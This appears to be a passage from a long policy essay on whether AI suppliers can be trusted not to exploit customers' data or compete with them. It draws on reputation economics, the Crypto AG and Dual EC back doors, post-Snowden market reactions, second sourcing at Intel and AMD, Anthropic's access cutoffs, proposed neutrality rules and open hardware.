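Klein and Leffler acknowledge that customers may talk to each other less than their model assumes. Customers may also forget, and new ones may not have heard about the cheating. The premium then has to be higher. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, found a deeper problem that arises even if customers remember everything.

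In one model of reputation, a long-lived seller faces a series of customers who each buy once. The seller may be a committed type, which always behaves honestly, or an ordinary type, which does whatever is most profitable. Customers see only results, not the seller's conduct. Results are good more often when the seller is honest, but they can be bad by chance. If honesty would not pay in a single sale, customers of an ordinary seller eventually learn its type, with probability one. From then on, the seller can do no better than it could have done with no reputation.

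An ordinary supplier must cheat at least some of the time. If the hospitals believed that even an ordinary supplier would be honest this month, they would expect both types to behave the same way, so they would blame bad drug advice on chance and keep the same opinion of the supplier. An ordinary supplier would then lose nothing from bad results and have no reason to be honest, so the hospitals' belief would be wrong. Because an ordinary supplier sometimes cheats, its results are slightly worse on average than a committed supplier's, and over enough months the hospitals can see the difference. This argument applies when the hospitals' decisions depend only on their current opinion of the supplier. Cripps and colleagues prove the result more generally.

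Even a patient supplier can let a valuable reputation slip away, because the better its reputation, the less a single month of cheating damages it. Suppose an honest supplier's results look good in nine months out of ten, and a cheating supplier's results look good in seven. Hospitals that are 50% sure their supplier is honest will be only 25% sure after one bad month, but hospitals that are 99% sure will still be 97% sure. So cheating can stay tempting month after month, even though the damage adds up. After 30 months of cheating, with 21 good months and nine bad ones, the hospitals that started out 99% sure would be about 50% sure.

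If customers could see the supplier's conduct perfectly, its reputation could last forever, because a single lapse would expose it and end its good name. A reputation can also last if customers never become certain whom they are dealing with, for instance because the management might change, since the supplier then has to keep proving itself. But the possibility of such a change, or type shift, also makes a promise harder to believe in advance.

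The result concerns the long run. Cripps and colleagues accept an earlier finding by Fudenberg and Levine that, counting from the start of the relationship, a sufficiently patient seller can benefit greatly from customers' uncertainty about its type. A young AI company that still has to build a reputation may have more reason to be honest than one that everybody already trusts.

The proof also assumes that customers who watch for long enough can tell from the results whether a supplier is honest or cheating. If a supplier copies data without leaving a trace, customers can't learn that it cheated. The supplier's reputation may then survive, but protecting that reputation gives it no reason to be honest.

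### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to encrypt the messages of diplomats, soldiers and spies. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of the Washington Post's 2020 investigation, draws on internal histories from both agencies.

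Crypto AG made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. The rigged machines used algorithms that the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, or its German counterpart could break. The agencies required each weakness to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as a mistake if someone found it. In the terms of Cripps and colleagues' model, the owners were making sure bad results looked like chance.

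Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two Dutch researchers who took part in the investigation, reports that Crypto AG became the preferred supplier to 80–90% of the world market and lists many customers who complained.

| When | Customer | Reason for suspicion | Company's answer | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Italy and Egypt | Found a weakness in one machine | A new algorithm, which the NSA could still break | Both still had contracts in the 1990s |
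| 1979 | Argentina's navy | Found a weakness in the main product line | An NSA-designed repair | Accepted it |
| Early 1980s | Chile | Thought the algorithms were weak | An algorithm made only for Chile | Stayed |
| 1982 | Argentina | Britain had read its messages in the Falklands War | Blamed an old voice scrambler | Kept buying |
| 1986–92 | Iran | President Reagan revealed that the US had read messages from Libya, another customer | Paid $1 million to free a salesman | Resumed buying almost at once |
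| 1994–95 | At least six countries, including Italy, Egypt and Saudi Arabia | Press and television reports | Public denials | Cancelled or suspended contracts |

The sources disagree about why Iran arrested the salesman, Hans Bühler. The Post attributes the arrest to Iran's old suspicions. Crypto Museum reports that there was no mention of rigged machines in the Iranian charges, and that the CIA later concluded Iran wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian held in Switzerland.

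Klein and Leffler assume that customers tell each other when a supplier cheats, but in 1979 Argentina's navy did not warn Crypto AG's other customers about the weakness it had discovered. According to Crypto Museum, the navy wanted to read its neighbours' messages and wanted Crypto AG to promise not to tell them about the weakness. A customer that discovers a flaw may gain more by using it than by publishing it. Hospitals have less reason to spy on each other, but a hospital that found its AI supplier reading patients' notes might well prefer a quiet settlement to a public scandal about its own data protection.

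Customers also struggled to find a better supplier. Crypto Museum estimates that the NSA could read 96% of the traffic it intercepted from Crypto AG's electronic machines, but only 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss rival. An honest alternative existed, but buyers couldn't identify it. Crypto AG's owners ran smear campaigns against competitors and bribed officials. Egypt eventually bought from an Austrian firm, Mils Elektronik, which the BND also controlled at the time, although Crypto Museum can't establish whether the BND had weakened Mils's machines.

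The Soviet Union and China distrusted Crypto AG and never bought from it, and Saddam Hussein insisted that Iraq make its own cipher equipment. Most AI customers can't do either, because they can't train a frontier model themselves.

Losing customers hurt the company, but its owners didn't run it for profit. By the mid-1990s it would have gone out of business without American money, and the CIA kept it going until 2018 to read its customers' messages. Many governments never replaced their machines. Swiss neutrality didn't protect customers either. According to SecurityWeek, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had benefited from the arrangement.

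Crypto AG is an extreme case because its owners bought it to spy on its customers. A company that considers spying but decides against it for fear of exposure leaves no such record, so we can't learn from cases like this one how often that fear prevents spying. But Crypto AG's customers were governments, some with their own code-breakers, and several found real weaknesses without learning who was responsible. A hospital would have a harder time detecting slightly biased advice from a model.

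The case also suggests that p, the chance of detection in the honesty condition, is the chance that someone notices the exploitation, tells the other customers, and convinces them that it was deliberate. If each step happens half the time, p is one in eight. The hospitals' supplier would then gain 50 by exploiting its access and expect to lose about 11.

### A standard that experts doubted

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can usually read the messages. In June 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, approved a method of generating them called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC.

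Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how the random-number generator's back door works. The generator uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and whoever chooses the points can keep a secret number that links them. With that number and a single output of the generator, they can predict everything it produces afterwards. Encryption systems routinely make some random numbers public, so an eavesdropper who had the secret number could get the output they needed.

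The NSA chose P and Q for Dual EC. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that the NSA had blocked a safer way of generating it and that he was "not allowed to publicly discuss" the idea. Kelsey also depended on the NSA for expertise. In notes on a draft of a related standard, he marked the "limit of my competence" and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" or another specialist could review a passage on methods like Dual EC.

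In 2006, two papers showed that the numbers Dual EC generated were not properly random. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door. NIST told a critic that it had no evidence anyone had the secret number, and kept the standard. By the end of that year, academic cryptographers considered Dual EC discredited.

Dual EC was still in use in September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that appeared to confirm the NSA had planted the weakness. Dozens of commercial software libraries included it. One was sold by the security company RSA, which had received $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made Dual EC the library's default, according to Reuters. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* names Microsoft's SChannel among the products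 that included Dual EC despite the warning from Microsoft's own researchers.

NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the news broke. In April 2014 it removed Dual EC from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST, 2014). It published the final standard the next year.

Six years of expert suspicion had less effect than a few days of news. Shumow and Ferguson could prove that a back door was possible, but not that anyone had the key. Most software developers have no time to evaluate such methods themselves, as Bernstein and colleagues point out, so they rely on standards bodies. Here the standards body, NIST, was relying on the NSA. Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists* reports that Edward Felten, a computer scientist on a panel that reviewed the affair, wrote that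 NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment". A hospital that chooses an AI service by its security certificates depends on the certifier in the same way that those developers depended on NIST.

### What customers do after exposure

Snowden's disclosures also gave customers a reason to punish American technology companies, because they showed that the NSA was collecting data through them. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours policies to promote technology, forecast in *The Economic Cost of PRISM on the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry* (August 2013) that American cloud companies could lose $22–35 billion by 2016. TechCentral.ie's *Snowden revelations may cost U.S. cloud providers billions, says study* noted at the time that no clear data showed a backlash. Fortune (2015) reported that ITIF by then thought losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, but ITIF gave no new total.

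The most specific sales figures come from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. Fortune's *Cisco may now be better at seeing the future* (2013) reported that quarterly orders fell 30% in Russia, 25% in Brazil, and 18% in each of China, India and Mexico. Orders in North America and Europe rose slightly.

Surveillance was probably only part of the reason Cisco's orders fell in emerging markets. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, called it a factor in China but not the major one across emerging markets, according to TahawulTech. BIIA's *Cisco results buffeted by macroeconomic conditions* reports that Cisco's finance chief found it hard to separate the effects of politics from those of the economy. China may also have been retaliating for American restrictions on Huawei, Cisco's Chinese rival. European orders grew, even though Europeans had as much reason to be angry as Brazilians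 did, since the NSA had monitored the German chancellor's phone.

The declines lasted in some countries. In the following quarter, Cisco's orders from Brazil, Russia, India and China together fell 12%, according to eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets*. In a later quarter, its sales fell 23% in China and 13% in Brazil, according to Business Insider's *Everything Cisco Is Saying About Emerging Markets Is Depressing*.

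A few customers left American suppliers outright. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* reports that ServInt, a web-hosting company, lost more than half of its overseas clients, and that the German government said it would end a contract with the phone company Verizon. Web hosting is easy to replace, which may be why ServInt lost so many clients.

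The large cloud companies kept growing after Snowden's 2013 disclosures. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016, although it might have grown faster without the disclosures. Surveys sponsored by Lieberman, a software vendor, even suggest that worry about government snooping declined. In November 2012, this worry discouraged 48% of respondents from using the cloud, while in March 2014 it led a third of security professionals to keep company data out of the cloud. Capacity Media's *Cover story* reports both figures but doesn't show that Lieberman asked the same question each time.

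Klein and Leffler offer one explanation for the mild reaction. When customers can't tell which firm supplied bad goods, the damage falls on the whole industry, and each firm has less reason to behave well. After 2013, foreign customers had trouble telling which American companies had resisted the NSA, and every large American cloud provider answered to the same government.

The June 2026 shutoff of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a different kind of exposure, because customers could see exactly what had happened. Days later, the Chinese company Zhipu released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026), an opinion piece by a former US intelligence officer. The share price reflects what investors expected customers to do. Governments also announced plans,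 and Adshead's *Data dive* (2026) describes a wave of EU and British measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

There is less evidence that customers actually switched. Anthropic's large share of API spending in Menlo Ventures' 2026 estimates doesn't suggest a mass departure. But Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and a global total could hide losses among the foreign customers who had most reason to leave. Customers may also have stayed because they blamed Washington instead of Anthropic. A hospital can take a year or more to replace a supplier, so some decisions made in June may not yet show up in spending.

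Pressure on its reputation quickly led Anthropic to drop the secrecy from its plan to weaken Claude's answers to some AI researchers. But the researchers could protest only because Anthropic had disclosed the plan, and the company lost little by making the change.

### Promises without a penalty

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on risks. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody monitored whether the companies kept them.

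Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then scored 16 companies using evidence each had published by the end of 2024. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 scored zero.

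A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. Some, such as Apple and Nvidia, may have good reasons to keep their security practices quiet, and some signatories barely develop models. AI companies also have a strong commercial interest in protecting their weights from theft, so the 17% probably reflects secrecy more than neglect.

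The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers. This could be because companies that get more public attention have more reputation to protect. A simpler possible explanation is that large AI developers have more safety staff and more to publish, and that the commitments suited their business better.

These results bear only partly on a promise not to exploit customers. The White House commitments mostly require actions that a company can advertise, whereas a company that keeps a promise not to spy usually has nothing to show. A supplier also has more reason to keep its word to a hospital, a paying customer that can take its business elsewhere, than to the general public, which the safety commitments protect. But the hospital would face the same difficulty as Wang and colleagues, who could not tell from public information whether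 low-scoring companies had broken their commitments or kept them quietly.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report on what they have done, for instance six months later. "We will never read your patients' notes" states a goal but not the evidence. The supplier could add that it will record every time an employee opens a stored note and give the hospital the log each month. The hospital could then start to check the promise, provided it had some way to know that the log was complete.

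## Can a supplier's business structure remove the temptation?

A hospital may be unable to tell whether its AI supplier copies its records, but it can see what the supplier sells. Copied billing records are worth far more to a supplier with an insurance business than to one without. Reputation and bonds increase what a supplier loses by exploiting customers. A supplier can also organise its business so that exploitation earns it little, or so that customers can easily leave. These arrangements address exploitation for commercial gain, but do little about a government that wants the records for its own purposes.

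### Staying out of customers' markets

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. Its customers, many of which compete with one another, have to give it their designs. According to TSMC's *Company Profile*, it made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. It has never sold chips under its own name, which TSMC presents as a guarantee that it "never competes with its customers".

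A company that sells no phones gains little from a stolen phone-chip design. It could sell the design to a customer's rival, but it would need a buyer who kept quiet. Staying out of its customers' markets lowers G, the gain from exploitation in the honesty condition. Suppose the hospitals' supplier could gain 50 from exploitation, including 40 from using their data to launch a competing service. If all customers leave after exposure, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of detection is at least 56%. Without the competing service, G is 10, and a chance of 11% is enough.

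Customers can also check whether TSMC is keeping its promise, because a product launch is public, even though a design could be copied in secret. They rely on something they can observe, like Schelling's vote buyer, who pays according to the election result. TSMC can still raise its prices or decide whose chips to make first when its factories are full.

Samsung, by contrast, competed with one of its largest chip customers. It supplied the processor, display and flash memory for the first iPhone in 2007, according to SemiAnalysis, and later became Apple's main rival in smartphones. Apple sued it for copying the iPhone in 2011. Fortune's *If Samsung doesn't supply Apple's processors, who will* (2012) reported one analyst's estimate that moving to another manufacturer would take Apple at least 12 to 18 months and "cost a fortune". Apple still made a deal with TSMC in 2013, and TSMC began shipping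 iPhone processors in the second quarter of 2014, according to MacRumors' *TSMC Now Shipping A-Series Processors to Apple for Future iOS Devices* (2014). TSMC made all iPhone processors from 2016.

Apple had other reasons to move. A second supplier gave it more bargaining power over prices. Some reports blamed production problems at Samsung, although a Samsung source called these exaggerated in MacRumors' *Samsung Manufacturing Issues Reportedly Overblown, May Split A8 Production with TSMC* (2014). In its lawsuit, Apple complained about features that anyone could see on a finished phone, and did not accuse Samsung's factories of leaking chip designs. Apple's move is therefore better evidence that companies dislike depending on a rival than that Samsung abused its access.

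Other companies have gone to some trouble to avoid the same position. *Outsourcing Induced by Strategic Competition* (Chen, Dubey and Sen, 2009) describes how BMW looked for a new supplier after Mercedes-Benz bought AEG, which had supplied both carmakers. In the early 1980s General Electric considered buying microwave ovens from Matsushita, the world leader and a major rival. It instead chose Samsung, then a small company with little experience of microwaves, and sent American engineers to Korea to help.

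Chen and colleagues show that a rival may lose such orders even when nobody fears exploitation. Suppose two companies sell the same product, but only one can make a key component. If the other buys the component from an outside supplier, neither company knows how much the other will sell, and in a numerical example each earns 16. If it buys from its rival, the order reveals how much it plans to sell. The rival then expects a crowded market, so it cuts its own output and earns 9, while the customer earns 18. The rival would need at least 7 extra to accept the order, but the customer would pay at most 2 extra, so the rival quotes a price that sends the customer to the outside supplier, even if that supplier is no more trustworthy.

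AEG's sale also shows a weakness in this kind of commitment, because BMW had no say in the takeover that made its supplier part of a competitor. A customer that relies on a supplier's neutrality therefore needs a way to leave if the supplier is sold.

None of the leading AI companies has TSMC's structure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models to software companies as well as applications that compete with them. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* (2026) explains why they would be reluctant to stop selling applications, which offer better profit margins than models alone. Models from different companies have become similar, which pushes their prices down, while the companies have enormous building costs to recover. JP Morgan estimated that investors would need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products to earn a 10% return.

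An AI company can also enter its customers' markets more easily than TSMC could. A chip manufacturer would have to hire designers and build a brand, whereas an AI company already has a model that can do much of the customer's work and may only need to add specialised instructions and a sales team. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell information and software to lawyers, fell significantly.

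### Creating one's own rival

A supplier that won't stop competing in its customers' markets can make it easier for them to switch suppliers. One way is *second sourcing*, in which a company licenses another manufacturer to make its product. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows why even a monopolist can gain by doing this. Customers often have to spend money on equipment, training or testing before they can use a new product. Once they have, the monopolist can raise its price, and customers who expect this may never buy.

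Suppose a service is worth 100 a year to a customer for two years and costs the supplier 20 a year to provide. The customer also pays a one-time setup cost, and the supplier can't bind itself to a price for the second year. By then the customer has already paid the setup cost, so a monopolist will charge 100, the full value of the service. If it has licensed a rival that customers can switch to for free, competition pushes the second-year price down to 20.

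| Setup cost | Licensed rival in year two? | Most the customer will pay in year one | Price in year two | Supplier's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | Yes | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| 130 | No | −30 | 100 | 0, because nobody buys |
| 130 | Yes | 50 | 20 | 30 |

With a setup cost of 60, the supplier doesn't need to license a rival, because a first-year price of 40 makes up for the 100 that customers expect to pay in the second year. With a setup cost of 130, the supplier would have to pay each customer 30 to sign up. That would attract people who took the money and never used the service, so the supplier can't do it and sells nothing. Licensing a rival makes each customer 80 better off in the second year, so the customer will pay 50 in the first, and the supplier earns 30.

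The supplier could keep earning income in the second year by charging the rival a royalty of 50 per customer, which would raise the second-year price to 70. It would then have to give the service away in the first year, but its total profit would still be 30. The royalty has to be fixed before customers pay the setup cost, because otherwise the supplier could raise it afterwards and push the price back to 100.

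The same reasoning applies to spying and poor service, because customers who can switch for free can leave over those too. The dominant supplier with locked-in customers risked losing only 36 to gain 50. If it licensed a rival and lost half its sales, being caught could cost it all its remaining future business, worth 90. It would then have a reason to be honest, provided customers were certain to find out.

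A second source doesn't help customers detect abuse, however. If two companies run the same AI model, both versions will have any bias that the maker trained into it. Switching would protect a hospital only from abuses by whoever runs the model.

The second source also has to be independent of the first. Amazon offers Anthropic's models on its own cloud, but Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule applies there too, and Amazon withdrew Fable 5 when Anthropic asked. An independent second source would have a licence that Anthropic could not revoke, its own copy of the weights, and the right to set its own terms.

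### Intel and AMD

In 1981 IBM chose Intel's 8088 processor for its first personal computer. IBM told Intel to license the design to other manufacturers, to secure IBM's supply and keep prices down (Halfhill, 2009, *How Intel Got Big*). Such demands were common when chip factories were unreliable, and Intel wasn't yet powerful enough to refuse. IBM's pressure therefore explains the licences at least as well as Farrell and Gallini's theory does.

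Intel had its own reasons too. It wanted its processor family to become the industry standard, and approached another chipmaker, AMD, to act as second source. AMD had been planning to work with Zilog, a competitor of Intel, and wanted assurance that Intel would not shut it out of later chips. In February 1982 the two companies signed a ten-year agreement that let each make the other's products, but AMD had to earn its rights to new Intel chips by offering products that Intel accepted in exchange. These facts come from the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994).

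In mid-1984 Intel secretly decided to stop accepting products from AMD, so that it would be the only source of the 386, its next processor. It let AMD and computer makers believe otherwise because it feared that customers would buy less if they knew. An Intel manager wrote in 1985 that the company did not need a second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one".

Intel sold 30% of 8088 chips, 65% of the next generation, the 286, and all of the 386s. It lost $173 million in 1986 and made a profit of $248 million in 1987. The 386 had cost more than $100 million to develop, and Intel's factories had become reliable enough that customers had less reason to fear shortages. IBM had also lost influence as other companies began making compatible computers.

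AMD took the dispute to arbitration in 1987. It planned to ask for $500 million and the rights to the 386, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). After 355 days of hearings, the arbitrator found that Intel had breached its duty to act in good faith, but also that the agreement had not obliged Intel to accept the products that would have earned AMD the 386. AMD had worsened its own position by waiting too long to develop an alternative. It received more than $10 million for breaches involving other products, and the right to use any Intel technology in its own version of the 386, which it had started selling in March 1991, more than five years after Intel began selling the original.

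Intel's promise failed because the licence gave customers a second source for the chip they were buying, but their investment in software tied them to Intel's later chips as well. Farrell and Gallini's two-period example leaves out this dependence on later chips. Intel needed a second source to win customers over to its processor family, and dropped it once they had little choice but to stay. To prevent this, AMD would have needed rights to future generations of chips that did not depend on Intel's consent.

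Customers eventually got an alternative when AMD learned to design its own compatible processors, though Halfhill estimates that AMD took about 15 years to match Intel's. Intel then tried to limit AMD's sales in other ways. From 2002 to 2007, it offered computer makers rebates and contracts that rewarded them for buying little or nothing from AMD (Grigolon and Sovinsky, 2026). Intel paid billions of dollars in fines and settlements as a result.

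### Promises without structure

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp's founders told users that nothing would change. Facebook told the European Commission, which had to approve the deal, that it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, which could then link the accounts and improve its advertising.

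The Commission found that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, about 1% of the company's profit for the previous year, for giving misleading information. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The fine did not undo the merger or separate the data. Because Facebook owned both services and earned its money from advertising, it still had a reason to combine them and could do so without anyone's help.

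Amazon sells its own products alongside those of independent sellers, and its systems record what those sellers sell and at what price. In July 2019 an Amazon lawyer told the US Congress that the company didn't use individual sellers' data to compete with them. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2020 that employees had used such data to develop Amazon's own-brand products. In July 2020 Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told Congress that Amazon had a policy against this but that he couldn't guarantee employees had always followed it.

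The European Commission objected that independent sellers' private data was flowing into the automated systems of Amazon's retail business. In December 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Amazon not to use that data in its retail business, whether through employees or software. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. An independent trustee monitors the company and reports to the Commission. If Amazon breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly worldwide sales without having to prove a breach of competition law. Amazon's 2022 sales were $514 billion, so the largest possible fine would have been about $51 billion.

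In the honesty condition, the trustee raises p, the chance of detection, and the threat of a fine raises F. Amazon's gain from using the data stays the same because it still competes with the sellers, so the trustee has to keep monitoring. The commitment on data also lasts only five years. According to Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Europe's Digital Markets Act has made a similar ban permanent for the largest platforms but doesn't list AI among the services it covers. They also warn that companies often only partly carry out voluntary commitments of this kind.

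### When an AI customer becomes a competitor

Windsurf, a start-up, sold a programming assistant that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. By April 2025 its annualized revenue was about $100 million. According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), the press reported in early May that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end the company's direct access to several Claude models within five days. Some frustrated users left for other products.

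An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships" because its capacity was limited. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said more directly that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point to another motive, since Anthropic had recently launched its own programming assistant, Claude Code.

Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. By January 2026 Windsurf was offering Claude models again, although it still competed with Claude Code.

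Anthropic has treated other developers of frontier models similarly. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI itself, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it stopped xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor, an independent programming tool. Brookings reports that xAI had been using Cursor to help train and test its own model, which Anthropic's terms forbid. Anthropic thereby controlled what its customer, Cursor, could sell to xAI.

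Cursor kept its access, even though its share of the market for AI programming tools was roughly equal to those of Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Anthropic seems to have been more concerned to avoid helping rival model developers than to block competing applications. But its terms forbid customers to use Claude for any "competing product or service", which could include a programming tool like Cursor's or a legal application.

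A supplier that competes with its customers can also exploit them without cutting them off. It could give its own application faster answers or the newest model first. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a US Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that the company could serve an AI developer it had partnered with.

Brookings doubts that cutting customers off is an effective way to defeat them. In March 2026 several companies offered models of similar quality for programming, and Chinese open-weight models were cheaper. A start-up that lost access to Claude could switch to one of these. The threat is more serious if all the leading suppliers enter the same market and enforce similar terms, or if the customer would need a year to rebuild its product.

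### Learning the customer's trade

A supplier might also learn a customer's business from its prompts, uploaded files and the answers it receives, then use that information to build a competing service. Dinneen and Vagle call this *replacement through knowledge acquisition*. They think software, law and finance are the most exposed industries, because their employees' prompts contain much of what the companies sell. The combined prompts of many employees could reveal more about a company than any single employee knows.

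The supplier could do this openly, by making access to its best model conditional on permission to use the data, or covertly, by breaking its contracts or exploiting gaps in them. Under current training methods, it would have to store large amounts of customer data for a later training run. Dinneen and Vagle expect that *continual learning*, in which a model updates itself from its interactions, could make this storage unnecessary. An auditor might then find no stored data, because the model would already have learned from those interactions.

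They say it is unclear whether any AI company is doing this, so their argument rests on incentives. AI companies have attracted investment on the expectation of very rapid growth, and one way to grow that fast is to move into their customers' industries. But some of a customer's most valuable knowledge may never appear in its prompts. Surgeons can't write down everything they know, and a hospital's standing with local doctors is not in its files. Customers can also keep sensitive work on their own machines, or hide from the supplier which customer sent a request.

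An AI company may be able to enter its customers' markets without using their secrets. Anthropic, for example, could have designed its legal tools from public information about what lawyers do. This makes abuse hard to prove, because a customer can see that its supplier has launched a competing service but not what the supplier used to build it.

American law offers limited protection. Suppliers promise in their contracts not to train on business customers' data, but the wording leaves room for other uses. Trade secret law protects specific pieces of information, but the value of customers' data may lie in patterns across millions of prompts. A court also may not be able to remove what a model has learned. Antitrust law is also a poor fit, as Dinneen and Vagle explain. The supplier isn't yet the customer's competitor when it collects the data, and when it later enters the customer's market,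 courts will usually see the added competition as good.

### Neutrality rules

Ramzanali and Rajan propose that Congress require AI suppliers to treat "similarly situated" customers alike, much as telephone companies had to. A supplier could still sell faster or better service at a higher price, but could not unreasonably favour particular customers, its own applications or companies it had invested in. Their draft law would forbid suppliers to charge customers for switching, to give affiliated companies priority when computing power was scarce, or to use private information from an outside application to compete with it. Suppliers could still refuse foreign adversaries and customers on sanctions lists, and act against fraud and security threats.

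They argue that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under this rule. That depends on whether a start-up that a rival is about to buy is "similarly situated" to one that isn't. The draft doesn't define the term, so courts would have to decide. Anthropic could argue that selling to Windsurf would soon have meant selling to OpenAI, and a rule that forced it to do so might help competitors copy its work.

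The exceptions might also be too narrow. The draft protects measures against malicious or illegal activity, but a competitor training its next model is doing nothing illegal. Anthropic would have to show that its limits on requests about building frontier AI were reasonable.

Some critics think competition makes such rules unnecessary, because a supplier that mistreats customers will lose them when a rival releases a better model. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can do lasting damage, since even a few months' lead may let a supplier take over a customer's market. Their argument is plausible for a start-up whose customers can leave within days, but less so for a hospital network, whose patients will not switch just because a competitor has better software.

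Dinneen and Vagle worry that regulating too early could stifle useful innovation, and accept that better services may sometimes require losses for customers. They suggest smaller steps, such as letting companies tell one another what data protections they have negotiated, so that customers with weak terms learn what to ask for. They also discuss a legal duty not to misuse customers' data. American telephone companies already have such a duty, and need a customer's consent before marketing other services based on what they learn from carrying that customer's calls. Fixed damages for each violation would spare customers from proving how much they had lost.

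The neutrality rule would let suppliers enter their customers' markets, and Brookings supports this because AI developers have skills that could improve applications. But a supplier could obey the rule and still put its customers at a disadvantage. If it charged everyone, including its own application, a very high price for the model, outside companies would have to pay it, while the supplier would only be moving money from one division to another.

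The ban on using private information might also miss many customers. It covers information from "a third-party app", so it would protect a company that builds a product on the supplier's model. But a hospital whose doctors type notes into the supplier's own assistant may have no such app, and so no protection.

Enforcement would be difficult even for the practices that the draft clearly forbids. The draft requires suppliers to publish their prices and their policies on service quality, but a regulator would have to check whether suppliers followed them. A regulator that compared average quality across customers would probably have missed Anthropic's original plan to weaken Fable 5's answers to a few AI researchers.

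## Can open hardware show that a chip has no back door?

A hospital network that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to trust a hosting company, but it still has to trust whoever designed and manufactured its chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small processor inside Nvidia's AI chips that reportedly has full access to the chip, including its memory. A back door in that processor could copy patients' notes while the model processed them, or shut down the chip. Nvidia keeps its chip designs secret, so the hospital can't check them for a back door.

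*Open hardware* is hardware whose maker publishes the design for anyone to inspect. It lets customers check part of a supplier's promise. How much they can check depends on what the supplier publishes and whether they can tell that the chip in their server matches the published design.

### From the design to the data centre

Engineers first describe a chip's logic in code. Design tools turn the code into a layout, a map showing where to place every *standard cell*, a small ready-made circuit that does one job, such as reversing a signal. A factory prints the layout in silicon, and the chip goes to a server maker and then to a data centre. The chip also receives firmware, which its maker may keep updating for years.

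| Stage | What customers can check if the maker publishes it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Logic design | Whether the circuits include a hidden function | Whether a subtle weakness is deliberate |
| Layout | Whether it matches the logic design | Whether the factory followed it |
| Silicon | Nothing directly; they have to photograph a chip and compare it with the layout | Whether the chips they didn't photograph are the same |
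| Firmware | What the code does | Whether the chip runs that code |
| Updates | What each update changes | What the maker will send next |

Public review doesn't always keep a weak design out of use, as the Dual EC standard showed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite Dual EC as a precedent for weaknesses that enter at the design stage. They recommend that designers justify every choice to reviewers who don't trust them, and that rivals design the component together if they remain suspicious. Under the first recommendation, the NSA's refusal to explain how it chose the points in Dual EC would have been reason enough to reject them.

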